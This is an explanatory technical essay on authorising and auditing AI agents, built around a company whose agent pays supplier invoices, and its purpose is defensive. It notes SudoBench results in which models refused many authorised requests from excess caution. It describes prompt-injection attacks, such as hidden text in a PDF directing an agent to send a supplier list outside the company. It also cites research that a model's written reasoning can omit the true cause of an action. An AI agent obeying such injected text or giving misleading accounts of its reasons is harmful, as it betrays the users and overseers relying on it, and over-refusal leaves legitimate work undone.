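RAR defines the structure and a few common fields, such as `actions` and `identifier`. Whoever defines the type `supplier_payment` has to choose the other fields, and the finance system has to enforce every field. Zhou and Zhang give an example of how this can fail. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the company's policy records that correctly. But the system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail, so the mail service correctly validates the credential and delivers the summary to Bob.

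They state the requirement as a formula. Let *P* be the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and checks that implement it, and *E* the effects those controls allow. If *α* translates these effects into the policy's own terms, then

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

where ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The delivery to Bob lies outside that set, even though the credential was valid.

Some limits depend on facts the agent learns only while working. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of the request "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can specify that amount before the agent has read the balance. Under PAuth, which the paper also describes, the user's request is itself the authorisation, so a service should accept only operations that follow from it, and no permission remains afterwards. Maya's company can avoid most of this problem by issuing the payment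 token only after the agent has read the invoice and matched it to an order.

A token's lifetime is the easiest limit to set and the one companies most often neglect. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that some production systems kept tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents to use. It recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations. The `aud` claim limits where a token can be used, so a token for the invoice mailbox won't work at the finance system if both services check the claim.

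The last limit is on who can use the token. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties it to a private key that the agent holds.

1. The agent generates a pair of keys. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token's `cnf` claim.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains the public key, a unique number, the time, the method and address of the request, and a hash of the token.
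3. The finance system checks the signature, compares the public key with the hash in the token, and rejects a proof whose number it has already seen.

Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the DPoP proof. DPoP does not cover the request body, which contains the amount and the bank account, so the company still needs the detailed permissions. It also does not stop an agent misled by a malicious invoice, because that agent has the private key and signs valid proofs.

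### What a stolen credential is worth

Suppose the company had given the agent a standing API key that permits 200 payments an hour of up to €5,000 each. A thief copies the key at nine in the morning, and nobody notices until five. If no one stops the payments before the money leaves, the exposure is

200 payments × 8 hours × €5,000 = €8,000,000

Each further limit reduces one of the factors.

| What the thief has | Most the thief can move |
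|---|---|
| Standing key, cancelled after eight hours | €8,000,000 |
| Token with the same permissions that expires after five minutes | About €83,000 |
| Token for invoice 20817 only | €4,180 |
| The same token with DPoP, but without the agent's private key | Nothing |

These are upper bounds, since a bank would probably question hundreds of payments to a new account. The third row assumes that the finance system refuses to pay one invoice twice. If the system also enforces the `payee` field, the thief can only make the company pay its real supplier.

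The table covers a stolen credential, but an attacker who controls the agent itself can wait for each new invoice and use the token issued for it. One copy of the agent handles about sixty invoices a day, which at €5,000 each comes to €300,000. Short token lifetimes do not help much against this attacker, and the limits on amount and payee matter most.

### Checking each request against a policy

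A token contains only information the authorisation server had when it issued the token. Other conditions can be checked only at the time of payment, such as whether someone changed the supplier's bank details the day before. The finance system can leave these decisions to a separate policy service, which the company can also use for its mailbox and order database. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how the two systems communicate. The finance system sends the requester's identity, the action, the resource and the circumstances. The policy service returns a decision, which the finance system enforces.

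The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) uses the example of an invoice agent much like Maya's. In its sample rule, the agent may make a payment if it has the invoice-agent role, the person behind it works in accounts payable, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list, and the risk score is below 70. Larger payments need a person's approval.

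The fraudulent invoice for €4,900 copies a real supplier, so it would pass every part of this rule except perhaps the risk score. The rule checks the supplier's name but not the account that receives the money. Requiring the account to match the one on file would stop the fraud. Software still can't check an instruction like "Pay only genuine invoices", but it can check for a changed account number, which a good deal of invoice fraud depends on.

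*OAuth Mission*, an individual draft from July 2026 hosted on the IETF's site, proposes narrow, short-lived tokens tied to an approved task for low-risk work, and an additional check at the moment of each action for agents that take consequential actions. *Task based authorization*, from the documentation of the open-source permission system OpenFGA, describes giving the task its own permissions. An application then checks both that Maya may access the invoice and that the task may.

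The policy service can also fail. For highly capable agents, the Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways to refuse requests when that happens, with a planned fallback such as returning the work to people. That rule is workable for the invoice agent because forty clerks can prepare payments by hand for an afternoon.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

When a vault gives an agent the password for an older system, instructions in a malicious document could cause the agent to reveal it. A broker keeps the password from the agent. The agent sends the broker a request such as "fetch order 5531", and the broker checks it, adds the password, forwards the request to the system and returns only the answer.

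Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. MiniScope handles an agent's requests for the length of a session without exposing reusable credentials. With SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials executes only the operation that matches it. Project Navi (2026), a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, goes further by putting the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in three separate containers, so that someone who gains control of the agent does not also control the other two.

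Companies also use such intermediaries when an agent calls its own model. In March, the OpenID Foundation observed that most interfaces for calling models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys. Some organisations ran gateways solely to keep those keys away from agents.

A broker stops an agent from leaking a password but not from misusing it. If a misled agent asks the broker to change a supplier's record, the broker adds the correct password and the request succeeds, unless a policy forbids it. The broker also holds every secret in one place, so it needs better protection than any single agent does.

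### Valid permissions used for a stranger's purpose

An attacker can use prompt injection to exploit an agent's access without stealing its credentials. For example, a PDF invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the supplier list to an outside address. An agent that follows the instruction uses its own access to send a list the attacker could not reach directly. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

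Zhou and Zhang separate information that may guide an agent from information that may extend its authority. For example, an agent can look up an approved recipient's address in the company directory. If a retrieved document includes an instruction to copy in someone else, that instruction can propose a new recipient but not approve one. The model reads both the directory entry and the document as text, so a system outside the model has to enforce the distinction.

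Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much a narrow credential helps. The experiment treats the model's mistake and the resulting harm as separate events. Let *q* be the action the model requests, *I* the set of actions its task permits, and *p* the permission system that receives the request. Then

*C*(*q*) = 1 if *q* ∉ *I*, and 0 otherwise

*H*(*q*, *p*) = *C*(*q*) if *p* lets the action run, and 0 otherwise

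*C* means that the model has left its task, and *H* means that damage followed. Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a malicious instruction in something the agent reads. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, produced 6,393 decisions after reading the instructions. Hagverdiyev then submitted each request unchanged to four versions of the service, so that chance differences in the models' behaviour could not affect the comparison.

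The models chose a forbidden action 2,054 times. With a broad token, 1,649 of these actions ran, and the rate for individual models ranged from 8.9% to 37.8%. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none ran, and the token blocked no permitted requests. DPoP and an external policy service showed no further benefit, which is unsurprising because these attacks involved no stolen tokens and the policy service applied the same limits.

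The result of zero depends on Hagverdiyev having written the correct permissions for every task by hand. It also covers only attacks that went outside those permissions. For example, an attack that told Maya's agent to prepare a €4,900 payment would stay within the agent's limits, and only a condition on the payee would catch it. The experiment held the models' decisions fixed, so the models did not make fewer mistakes.

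Larger models resist attacks better, but not completely. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sends 200 malicious invoices can expect about one to work.

Telling a model what it may do is weaker than enforcing those limits. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, and counts a pass only if the model carries out the first and refuses the second. In confused-deputy cases, giving models a list of the permissions in force raised the average pass rate from 4.9% to 51.8%. Many of the remaining failures in the benchmark came from excessive caution. In one group of tests, models that were told where each instruction came from refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0%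 of the authorised ones. A company that relied on the model's judgement would let some attacks through and leave some legitimate work, such as paying invoices, undone.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose the company lets Maya's agent write to suppliers about missing order numbers. The agent can now read purchase orders, which contain the prices the company pays, and send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a misled agent send one supplier's prices to a competitor. A service that checks each request separately will approve both reading the order and sending the email.

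Muruaga's response is to keep a record of what the agent has already done in a session, outside the agent's control. Let *U* be the set of action types the agent has used so far and *X* a list of forbidden pairs. The system refuses a new action *a* if

{*u*, *a*} ∈ *X* for some *u* ∈ *U*

Once the agent has read the purchase orders, the system blocks it from sending external mail for the rest of the session. An agent might get around this rule by copying the prices into a shared folder and sending them through an internal message, so the system can also forbid longer sequences of actions. Each session has budgets, for instance for irreversible actions and computing cost, and an agent that delegates work can pass on only what remains of its budgets.

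Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so that the result would not depend on how well any model resists attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Without limits | With session limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Stealing data, with one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| A single harmful action (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
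| Destroying data, in working office simulations | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering records, in the same simulations | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The second row is the most useful to a company that has to write its own list, because leaving out one pair let two fifths of the thefts through. Most of the attacks in the third row need only one permitted action, so no list of combinations can catch them. Muruaga also ran Progent, a system that checks individual tool calls against written policies, on the office simulations. Progent also stopped all the attacks there and had similar success on ordinary tasks. The price-list example is therefore a stronger argument for keeping a history than these benchmarks are.

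The limits also interfere with legitimate work. The agent's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person approved those actions. In Maya's case, banning external mail once the agent has read the orders would stop it from asking suppliers about them. A better rule would let it write only to the supplier named on the order it had read.

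Rules that forbid an agent from using certain pairs of permissions can block fewer legitimate tasks if they are checked only when the agent tries to use the second permission. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) checked three forbidden pairs before any task began, against all the permissions a department's agents held. The rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in one department, but 56 of the 57 would never have used both permissions in a pair. Checking at the second action would have allowed those 56, though Noyan did not test this.

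Muruaga's record covers one session, so an attacker who splits the theft across two sessions succeeds. The single-invoice tokens described above make this easier if each invoice starts a new session, because the agent can read prices during one invoice and send them during the next. The company should keep the history of each running copy of the agent for at least a working day, even though the tokens last only minutes.

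Repeating a permitted action can also break a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that submits a purchase, receives no answer and tries again, although the first attempt may have gone through. Ordinary software solves this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so that the service can detect the duplicate. But an agent may split the purchase in two or use another tool on its second attempt, and then the identifiers no longer match. Maya's finance system should therefore reserve the amount against the invoice number before the first attempt, and hold it until it confirms whether the purchase went through.

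### Choosing permissions from a task description

Finance IT can write the invoice agent's limits once, because every invoice needs the same few permissions with different numbers. But a general office assistant may receive a new kind of request every few minutes, and no administrator can prepare a template for each. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that people and software can both check. Several groups have since tried to automate the translation.

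In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the authorisation server decide which scopes an agent receives. A trusted intermediary records the user's request before the agent receives it, because a misled agent could describe a different task. When the agent later asks for scopes, a language model at the server compares them with the recorded request and grants only those that fit. El Helou and colleagues found that matching became less reliable as tasks needed more scopes. They also warn that access can be too narrow, leaving the agent without a permission it needs to finish the task.

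Noyan measured both faults on 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each description was labeled with the minimum permissions the task required, out of a set of 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run itself, on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

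| Method | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a necessary permission and precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged at least 0.90 across the 15 types. No setting of either model met both. When a necessary permission is missing, the agent fails the task or has to ask a person for it, which at RoBERTa's rate would happen in one task out of five.

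The security gain was nonetheless large. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared the total with that of an agent that held all fifteen. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4%. The measure overstates the benefit of any strict system because it counts a wrongly withheld permission as a gain, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The gap between the two figures is still a good argument for setting permissions by task when an employee's role covers many kinds of work.

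Other results look better on narrower problems. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports that its best model chose exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds. The tasks were synthetic, and the training data included descriptions of every available function. *SkillScope* (2026) judges individual actions, which is easier than predicting everything a task will need. It found 93.1% of the excessive actions, and 93.5% of the actions it flagged were in fact excessive.

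*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises AuthBench, a test in which ten frontier models both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks did not need. The models made more errors when requests were incomplete or loosely worded, as many office requests are.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which introduced Noyan's data, compared a model's labels with a person's on 60 tasks. The two sets of labels differed on 20 tasks, and a review found that the person had made a mistake on 10 of those.

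A classifier is safest inside a fixed limit that it cannot raise. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description, for instance through a forwarded email that the assistant treats as part of the request. Even then, the department's limit still applies. Maya's invoice agent does not need a classifier, because finance IT can write its list of permissions in an hour and a classifier would only add errors.

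### Asking a person

Companies often require human approval for actions their rules don't cover, but this works only when there are few requests. If each of Maya's sixty invoices involves five actions that need her consent, she receives 300 requests a day. At 20 seconds each, she spends 100 minutes, more than a fifth of an eight-hour day, supervising an agent meant to save her time. Even then, 20 seconds is barely enough to compare an invoice with an order.

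When an agent asks for approval too often, its user reads the requests less and approves them anyway. NIST compares this consent fatigue to an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password sends sign-in approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. NIST gives no figure for how often people approve agents' requests unread. The OpenID Foundation also warns of consent fatigue with agents that perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a session, and concludes that people should set policies in advance.

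People also make mistakes when they have time to think. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. Participants commonly allowed too much or too little. A model trained on their answers predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. Such a model could spare people many requests about routine data sharing. But because it learns to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, it is poorly suited to deciding whether to pay an invoice.

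Software that approves actions in place of a person has also failed in testing. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites an earlier stress test of one coding product's automatic mode, in which the checker approved most of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Many actions that changed something never reached the checker.

The company can choose how much each human approval covers.

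| Approval for | Requests to Maya per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 300 | She stops reading them |
| Each plan | 1 for a batch of sixty invoices | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Actions above a threshold | Perhaps 3 | An attacker can stay below it |

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests. Maya would approve the list of suppliers and amounts once, before the agent started. The plan limits the agent only if the authorisation server turns the approved list into tokens, because a malicious invoice can override a plan that exists only in the agent's instructions. Zhou and Zhang suggest approval in two stages when the agent needs to gather information before it can plan. Maya would first allow it to read the invoices, and then approve the payments it proposes.

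For thresholds, Muruaga calculates an impact score for every action:

*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ · irreversibility + *w*₂ · extent of damage + *w*₃ · sensitivity of the data

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights. A person must approve any action whose score exceeds the threshold. A threshold based only on the amount would miss the €4,900 invoice, which a fraudster has priced just under the limit. The company should also send Maya any payment to a new or recently changed account. If three invoices a day need her approval, she can spend five minutes on each, or 15 minutes in total. The best arrangement is for her to approve one plan for the routine batch and each exception separately.

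A click on "allow" shows only that someone or something using Maya's session pressed a button at a certain time. An agent that controls her browser could press the button itself, so the approval request should go to a separate device. The OpenID Foundation points to a standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for asking a user outside the agent's channel. The finance system should also write the text of the request from the payment data, because a misled agent could describe a payment to a stranger as routine.

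The system must also ensure that the payment the agent makes is the one Maya approved. Muruaga's system issues a one-time approval that contains a hash of the action and its details, so a later change to the account number invalidates it. With these precautions the company can show which payment Maya approved, although whether her approval makes her liable is a separate legal question. The company still cannot show that she read the request, and an invoice that fools the agent may also fool her.

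## Keeping records that show who did what and on whose authority

An approval that Maya gives in October is useful to an investigator in March only if the company has kept it and can connect it to the payment it allowed. Her agent's certificate and access tokens expire within hours or minutes, so by then the investigator has only the records.

### What the payment log leaves out

Once the agent has its own identity, the finance system's log line for Maya's payment records the agent, the running copy, the task, Maya, the invoice and the amount. If the supplier writes in January to say it never received the money, the line still won't show the PDF reader, the source of the agent's permission, what Maya asked for or which account the money went to.

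Other systems hold some of the missing facts. The authorisation server may have a list of the tokens it issued, and the mailbox may have a list of the files opened. But if each system uses its own identifiers, the investigator has to match the entries by time. The forty copies of the agent handle about five invoices a minute, so a token issued at 10:42:05 could belong to any of several jobs.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe the same gap in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They observe that traditional logs typically record a payment without linking it to the user's intent, the approvals or the delegation steps. The gap is harder to close when several organisations are involved. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a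 business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong, but each company has only its own log.

### Six linked records of one payment

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of audit record. Interaction records cover what people and agents tell each other, including approvals and refusals. Delegation records cover grants of authority, and action records cover requests to other systems. Authorisation-transition records cover each change in what an agent may do. Kühlewind and Birkholz also expect outside services to keep service records of the requests they receive.

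For Maya's payment, a simplified set might look like this:

```
trace=t-20817

int-1   10:40:12  interaction    actor=maya
        text="Prepare the payment for invoice 20817"

del-1   10:40:13  delegation     parent=int-1
        from=maya  to=finance/invoice-agent  copy=17
        scope=read_invoices,read_orders

del-2   10:40:31  delegation     parent=del-1
        from=finance/invoice-agent  to=finance/pdf-reader
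        scope=read_invoice_20817  expires=10:44:00

auth-1  10:42:05  authorisation  parent=del-1
        before=read_invoices,read_orders
        after=read_invoices,read_orders,prepare_payment_20817
        trigger=order_matched  by=authorisation-server
        expires=10:47:00

act-1   10:42:07  action         parent=auth-1
        actor=finance/invoice-agent  copy=17  on_behalf_of=maya
        operation=prepare_payment  target=finance-system

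srv-1   10:42:07  service        parent=act-1
        recorded_by=finance-system  amount=EUR 4180
        payee_account=ending 3021  result=accepted
```

All six records of the job share the trace identifier at the top, so one search finds them. A record's `parent` field identifies the record that led to it. The investigator can follow these links from the payment back through the permission and the grant to Maya's request. The second delegation record shows that the PDF reader took part, and the service record contains the account that was to receive the money.

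The authorisation record is needed because an agent's permissions can change during a job. At 10:41 the agent could only read. It gained permission to prepare this one payment at 10:42:05 and lost it at 10:47. An auditor who sorts these records by time can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. A payment at 10:48 would have been unauthorised, even though the agent had permission two minutes earlier.

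The systems have to pass the trace identifier and the parent link, both part of the *audit context*, with each request. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting them in the web request's headers or in the access token. No central service has to match the records afterwards, but a system that drops the context breaks the trail at that point. Maya's company might need a gateway in front of an older purchase-order database to add the missing identifiers.

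The context is safer in the token than in a header. A misled agent could write another job's trace identifier into a header and attach its action to Tom's work, but it can't change an identifier inside a token without invalidating the authorisation server's signature.

### Why the agent cannot be the only witness

If the invoice agent writes all six records, they can't independently corroborate one another, because they all come from the software under investigation. A malicious PDF that causes the agent to pay the wrong account might also cause it to log the right one. The company that runs the agent also has a conflict of interest, so a supplier in a dispute has little reason to accept a log that the company could have edited. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring but can't provide non-repudiation to a third party.

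They propose that each participant record its own part. The system where Maya types her request records it, the authorisation server records the permission, and the finance system records the payment as it arrived. To hide a false payment, someone would then have to alter or suppress records in several systems, and an auditor could compare the records that remained.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes the action record. In its overview, the agent writes it, but in its definition, the record is made at the boundary where the action took effect, which here is the finance system. This matters in a dispute because the company would need the finance system's service record to confirm a record written by the agent.

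The records should also go to a store where the agent can add records but not change them. The draft also permits a simpler arrangement: each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with, so each side has a copy of what the other reported at the time. This gives some protection against later changes, but an operator that runs both the agent and its store can still leave things out.

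Sato's (2026) competing proposal, the Governance Audit Record, would take recording away from the agent. A separate component, the governance kernel, would generate and sign the records, and neither the agent nor its operator could suppress them. Attestation would show that the approved kernel was running. This would make it much harder for a compromised agent to keep its actions out of the record, but the kernel can record only what passes through it. If the agent found another route to the finance system, only the finance system would have a record of the payment.

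### Making later changes visible

A separate store doesn't prevent its own administrator from editing the records. Cryptography can't prevent that either, but it can make the edit visible. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash calculated from its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the text of record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

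A toy hash chain shows how this works. It starts from 0, and each new hash is the last three digits of the payment in euros plus 7 times the previous hash.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,250 | 7 × 0 + 1,250 = 1,250 | 250 |
| 2 | €4,180 | 7 × 250 + 4,180 = 5,930 | 930 |
| 3 | €960 | 7 × 930 + 960 = 7,470 | 470 |

Suppose an administrator steals €630 and covers it by changing the second payment to €4,810. The hash of entry 2 should now be 560 (7 × 250 + 4,810 = 6,560), not the stored 930. If the administrator replaces it with 560, the stored hash of entry 3 is also wrong, because it should now be 880. The administrator has to recalculate the hash of every later entry to make the chain consistent again.

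Someone who controls the whole log can do that, and then only a person who kept the old final hash, 470, somewhere else can detect the change. Maya's company could send the latest hash to its outside auditors every hour, which would leave an administrator at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. The outside copy also exposes deletions at the end of the log, which leave a shorter chain that is still consistent.

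The toy hash is too weak for real use. If the administrator had changed €4,180 to €1,180, the hash would still have been 930. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

A hash chain does not show who wrote an entry, so the finance system can also sign each record with its private key, creating a signed statement. An administrator without the key can't write a convincing replacement but can still delete the statement, which is why the company needs the chain as well.

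With a transparency log, another party holds the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use the design from Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), an IETF working group whose architecture was still a draft when they cited it.

1. The company's auditing service signs a statement that contains the record or a hash of it.
2. The transparency service checks that this signer may register statements of this kind.
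3. It adds the statement to a log that it can extend but not rewrite, and returns a signed receipt tied to the statement's position in the log.
4. The company keeps the receipt with the record. An auditor can later use it to confirm that the statement was in the log.

An auditor can check a receipt without downloading the whole log, because logs of this kind usually arrange their hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. If every invoice produces six records, Maya's company creates 14,400 a day, or about 1.9 million in 130 working days. A proof that one record is among them needs only 21 hashes, or less than 700 bytes.

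A dishonest transparency service could show different histories to different people. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that companies needing protection against this register records with several services and compare them. They also want important records to be registered before leaving the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows. Until a record is registered, it has no outside protection.

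| Measure | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Changes by the agent | Changes by the store's administrator |
| Hash chain | Edited or missing entries | A complete rewrite, unless someone outside has a recent hash |
| Signed statement | Edits and forged authorship | Deletion, or misuse of the signing key |
| Transparency log | Changes after registration | Events that nobody registered |

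For payments inside one company, a separate store and an hourly hash sent to the auditors provide most of the benefit of a transparency log. A transparency log is worth the extra work when two organisations may end up in a dispute and neither accepts the other's records.

### An unaltered record can still be false

All of these methods protect a record once it is written. If the PDF reader misreads an account number, the company will have a signed and registered record of the wrong number. The receipt proves that the record existed when it was registered, and attestation can prove which software produced it, but neither proves that the number matches the invoice.

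Auditors therefore need records from parties that independently observed the same event. The bank's statement can confirm which account received the money, and a hash of the original PDF can confirm that the archived file is the one the agent read. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or if the operators of all the roles collude. The architecture also doesn't address whether the model behind the agent is trying to do what its user wants.

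A missing record can also be evidence. The draft allows a record to note that attestation evidence was unavailable, or that the agent failed to refer an action to a person when it should have. An agent that skipped an approval may not log the omission, so some system has to compare the payments with the approval rules to create the second kind of record.

The model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than any of this. The draft would let interaction records include a model's reasoning where the vendor exposes it. A log might contain the sentence "The account matches the one on file, so I will prepare the payment." The model produced that text before it acted, but the text may omit the real cause of the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints to the answer and looked at cases where a hint changed the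 response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both are old models, but the result is a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a full explanation.

An investigator can still use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look, without having to believe it. If the agent wrote that the accounts matched, the supplier database should have a service record of the lookup at about 10:41. If it doesn't, the agent probably never checked.

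### The proposal for an IETF working group

Maya's company can keep these records today using its own field names. It will need a common format when it wants to connect its records with a supplier's. Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted the first version of their architecture in May 2026 and proposed a new IETF working group, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), to write the standards. Their plan covered an architecture, record formats, extensions to protocols such as OAuth, and advice on running the system. The group would not decide which records a company must keep.

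Within a day, the engineer Thomas Fossati pointed out "quite a lot of overlap" with the groups already working on workload identity, OAuth, SCITT and attestation. He called the overlap both good and bad and suggested telling those groups about the plan. Brooks (2026) asked how agents would prove their identity. Later in the thread, Kühlewind replied that the new group would not define any identity mechanisms of its own, and she added a sentence to the charter to make this clear.

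Sweeney (2026), who is building a product for delegating credentials, wanted the plan to cover more, arguing that many shopping sites have no OAuth server and recognise a user only by a browser cookie. A record of an agent's actions that depends on OAuth would end at such a site. Kühlewind (2026) replied that the architecture should also work with other forms of authorisation, but that combining different kinds of delegation chain was outside the group's scope.

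*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) formally requested a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants discuss whether a subject needs a new group, with an expected attendance of about 100. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's published history gives no reason. The overlap may have played a part. A participant in a June meeting on workload identity had also noticed it, according to the chat log (IETF, 2026).

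The session took place at the San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of draft solutions. Speakers were to cover consumers' agents, cloud service setup in large companies, and audio and text auditing. Flanagan mentions the session in her 1 December account of the meeting but does not report whether participants wanted a working group. The September draft has no formal standing in the IETF, and its field names are placeholders.

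Fossati's objection is a good argument for a narrow group. According to the request, the work needs only one entirely new thing, a data model for the records, and the rest is profiles and extensions of what other groups have built. But each of those groups deals with only one part of the trail. For example, an OAuth token doesn't contain Maya's request, and a SCITT receipt doesn't show whether her permission had expired. Somebody has to define the links between these parts, and a small group with only that task would be less likely to duplicate existing work than the broad one in the May charter.

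### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most direct logging rules, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit. An agent that matches supplier invoices is probably not among them.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

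These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so a company should check the version of the Act in force before relying on the later dates.

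A company could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still be unable to tell who authorised an action. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but not a record of who delegated authority.

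Financial rules come closer to addressing who acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as requiring transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable. Their description combines several different duties. Sarbanes–Oxley requires the management of US-listed companies to assess internal controls over financial reporting, which can include the controls on an agent that prepares payments.

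Under Article 72 of the Payment Services Directive, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment has to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. A record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Business customers can agree with their bank to waive this rule, so Maya's company should read its contract before giving an agent access to its bank account.

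The most explicit duty to record who did what is in Rule 17a-4, a US securities rule for brokers and dealers. A firm that stores its records electronically can either use storage that nobody can alter or keep a complete audit trail of changes. The trail must include the time of each change and, where applicable, the identity of the individual who made it. The rule doesn't specify how to record identity when an agent made the change. Naming both the agent and the employee it acted for is safer because it doesn't present the agent's work as the employee's own.

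### Whether people can trace a failure from the logs

A complete log can still be very hard to use. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best result for the exact step was 14.2%.

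The study measured how well models read logs, not whether the logs contained enough information. People were able to label the failures, although some cases took them a long time and much debate. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The difference between the two scores matters to Maya's company. Finance IT can switch off the PDF reader once it knows the reader was at fault, but to prevent the next failure it has to find the exact step and learn whether the reader received a damaged file, misread a digit or followed a hidden instruction. Parent links should make that step easier to find, because they show which record led to which. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft contains sample records but no experiment in which investigators try to trace a failure with and without the links.

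### What the records reveal about Maya

The main drawback of keeping these records is that they reduce the privacy of the people whose requests they contain. Storage is a smaller concern, since 1.9 million records of one kilobyte each take up only about two gigabytes.

Flanagan argues that an agent's records can reveal more than a person's browsing history does. A list of airline websites shows that a person may be planning a trip. An instruction to an agent might ask for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the person to a job interview without the employer finding out. A record of that instruction contains the person's purpose, their limits and what they were willing to leave to software.

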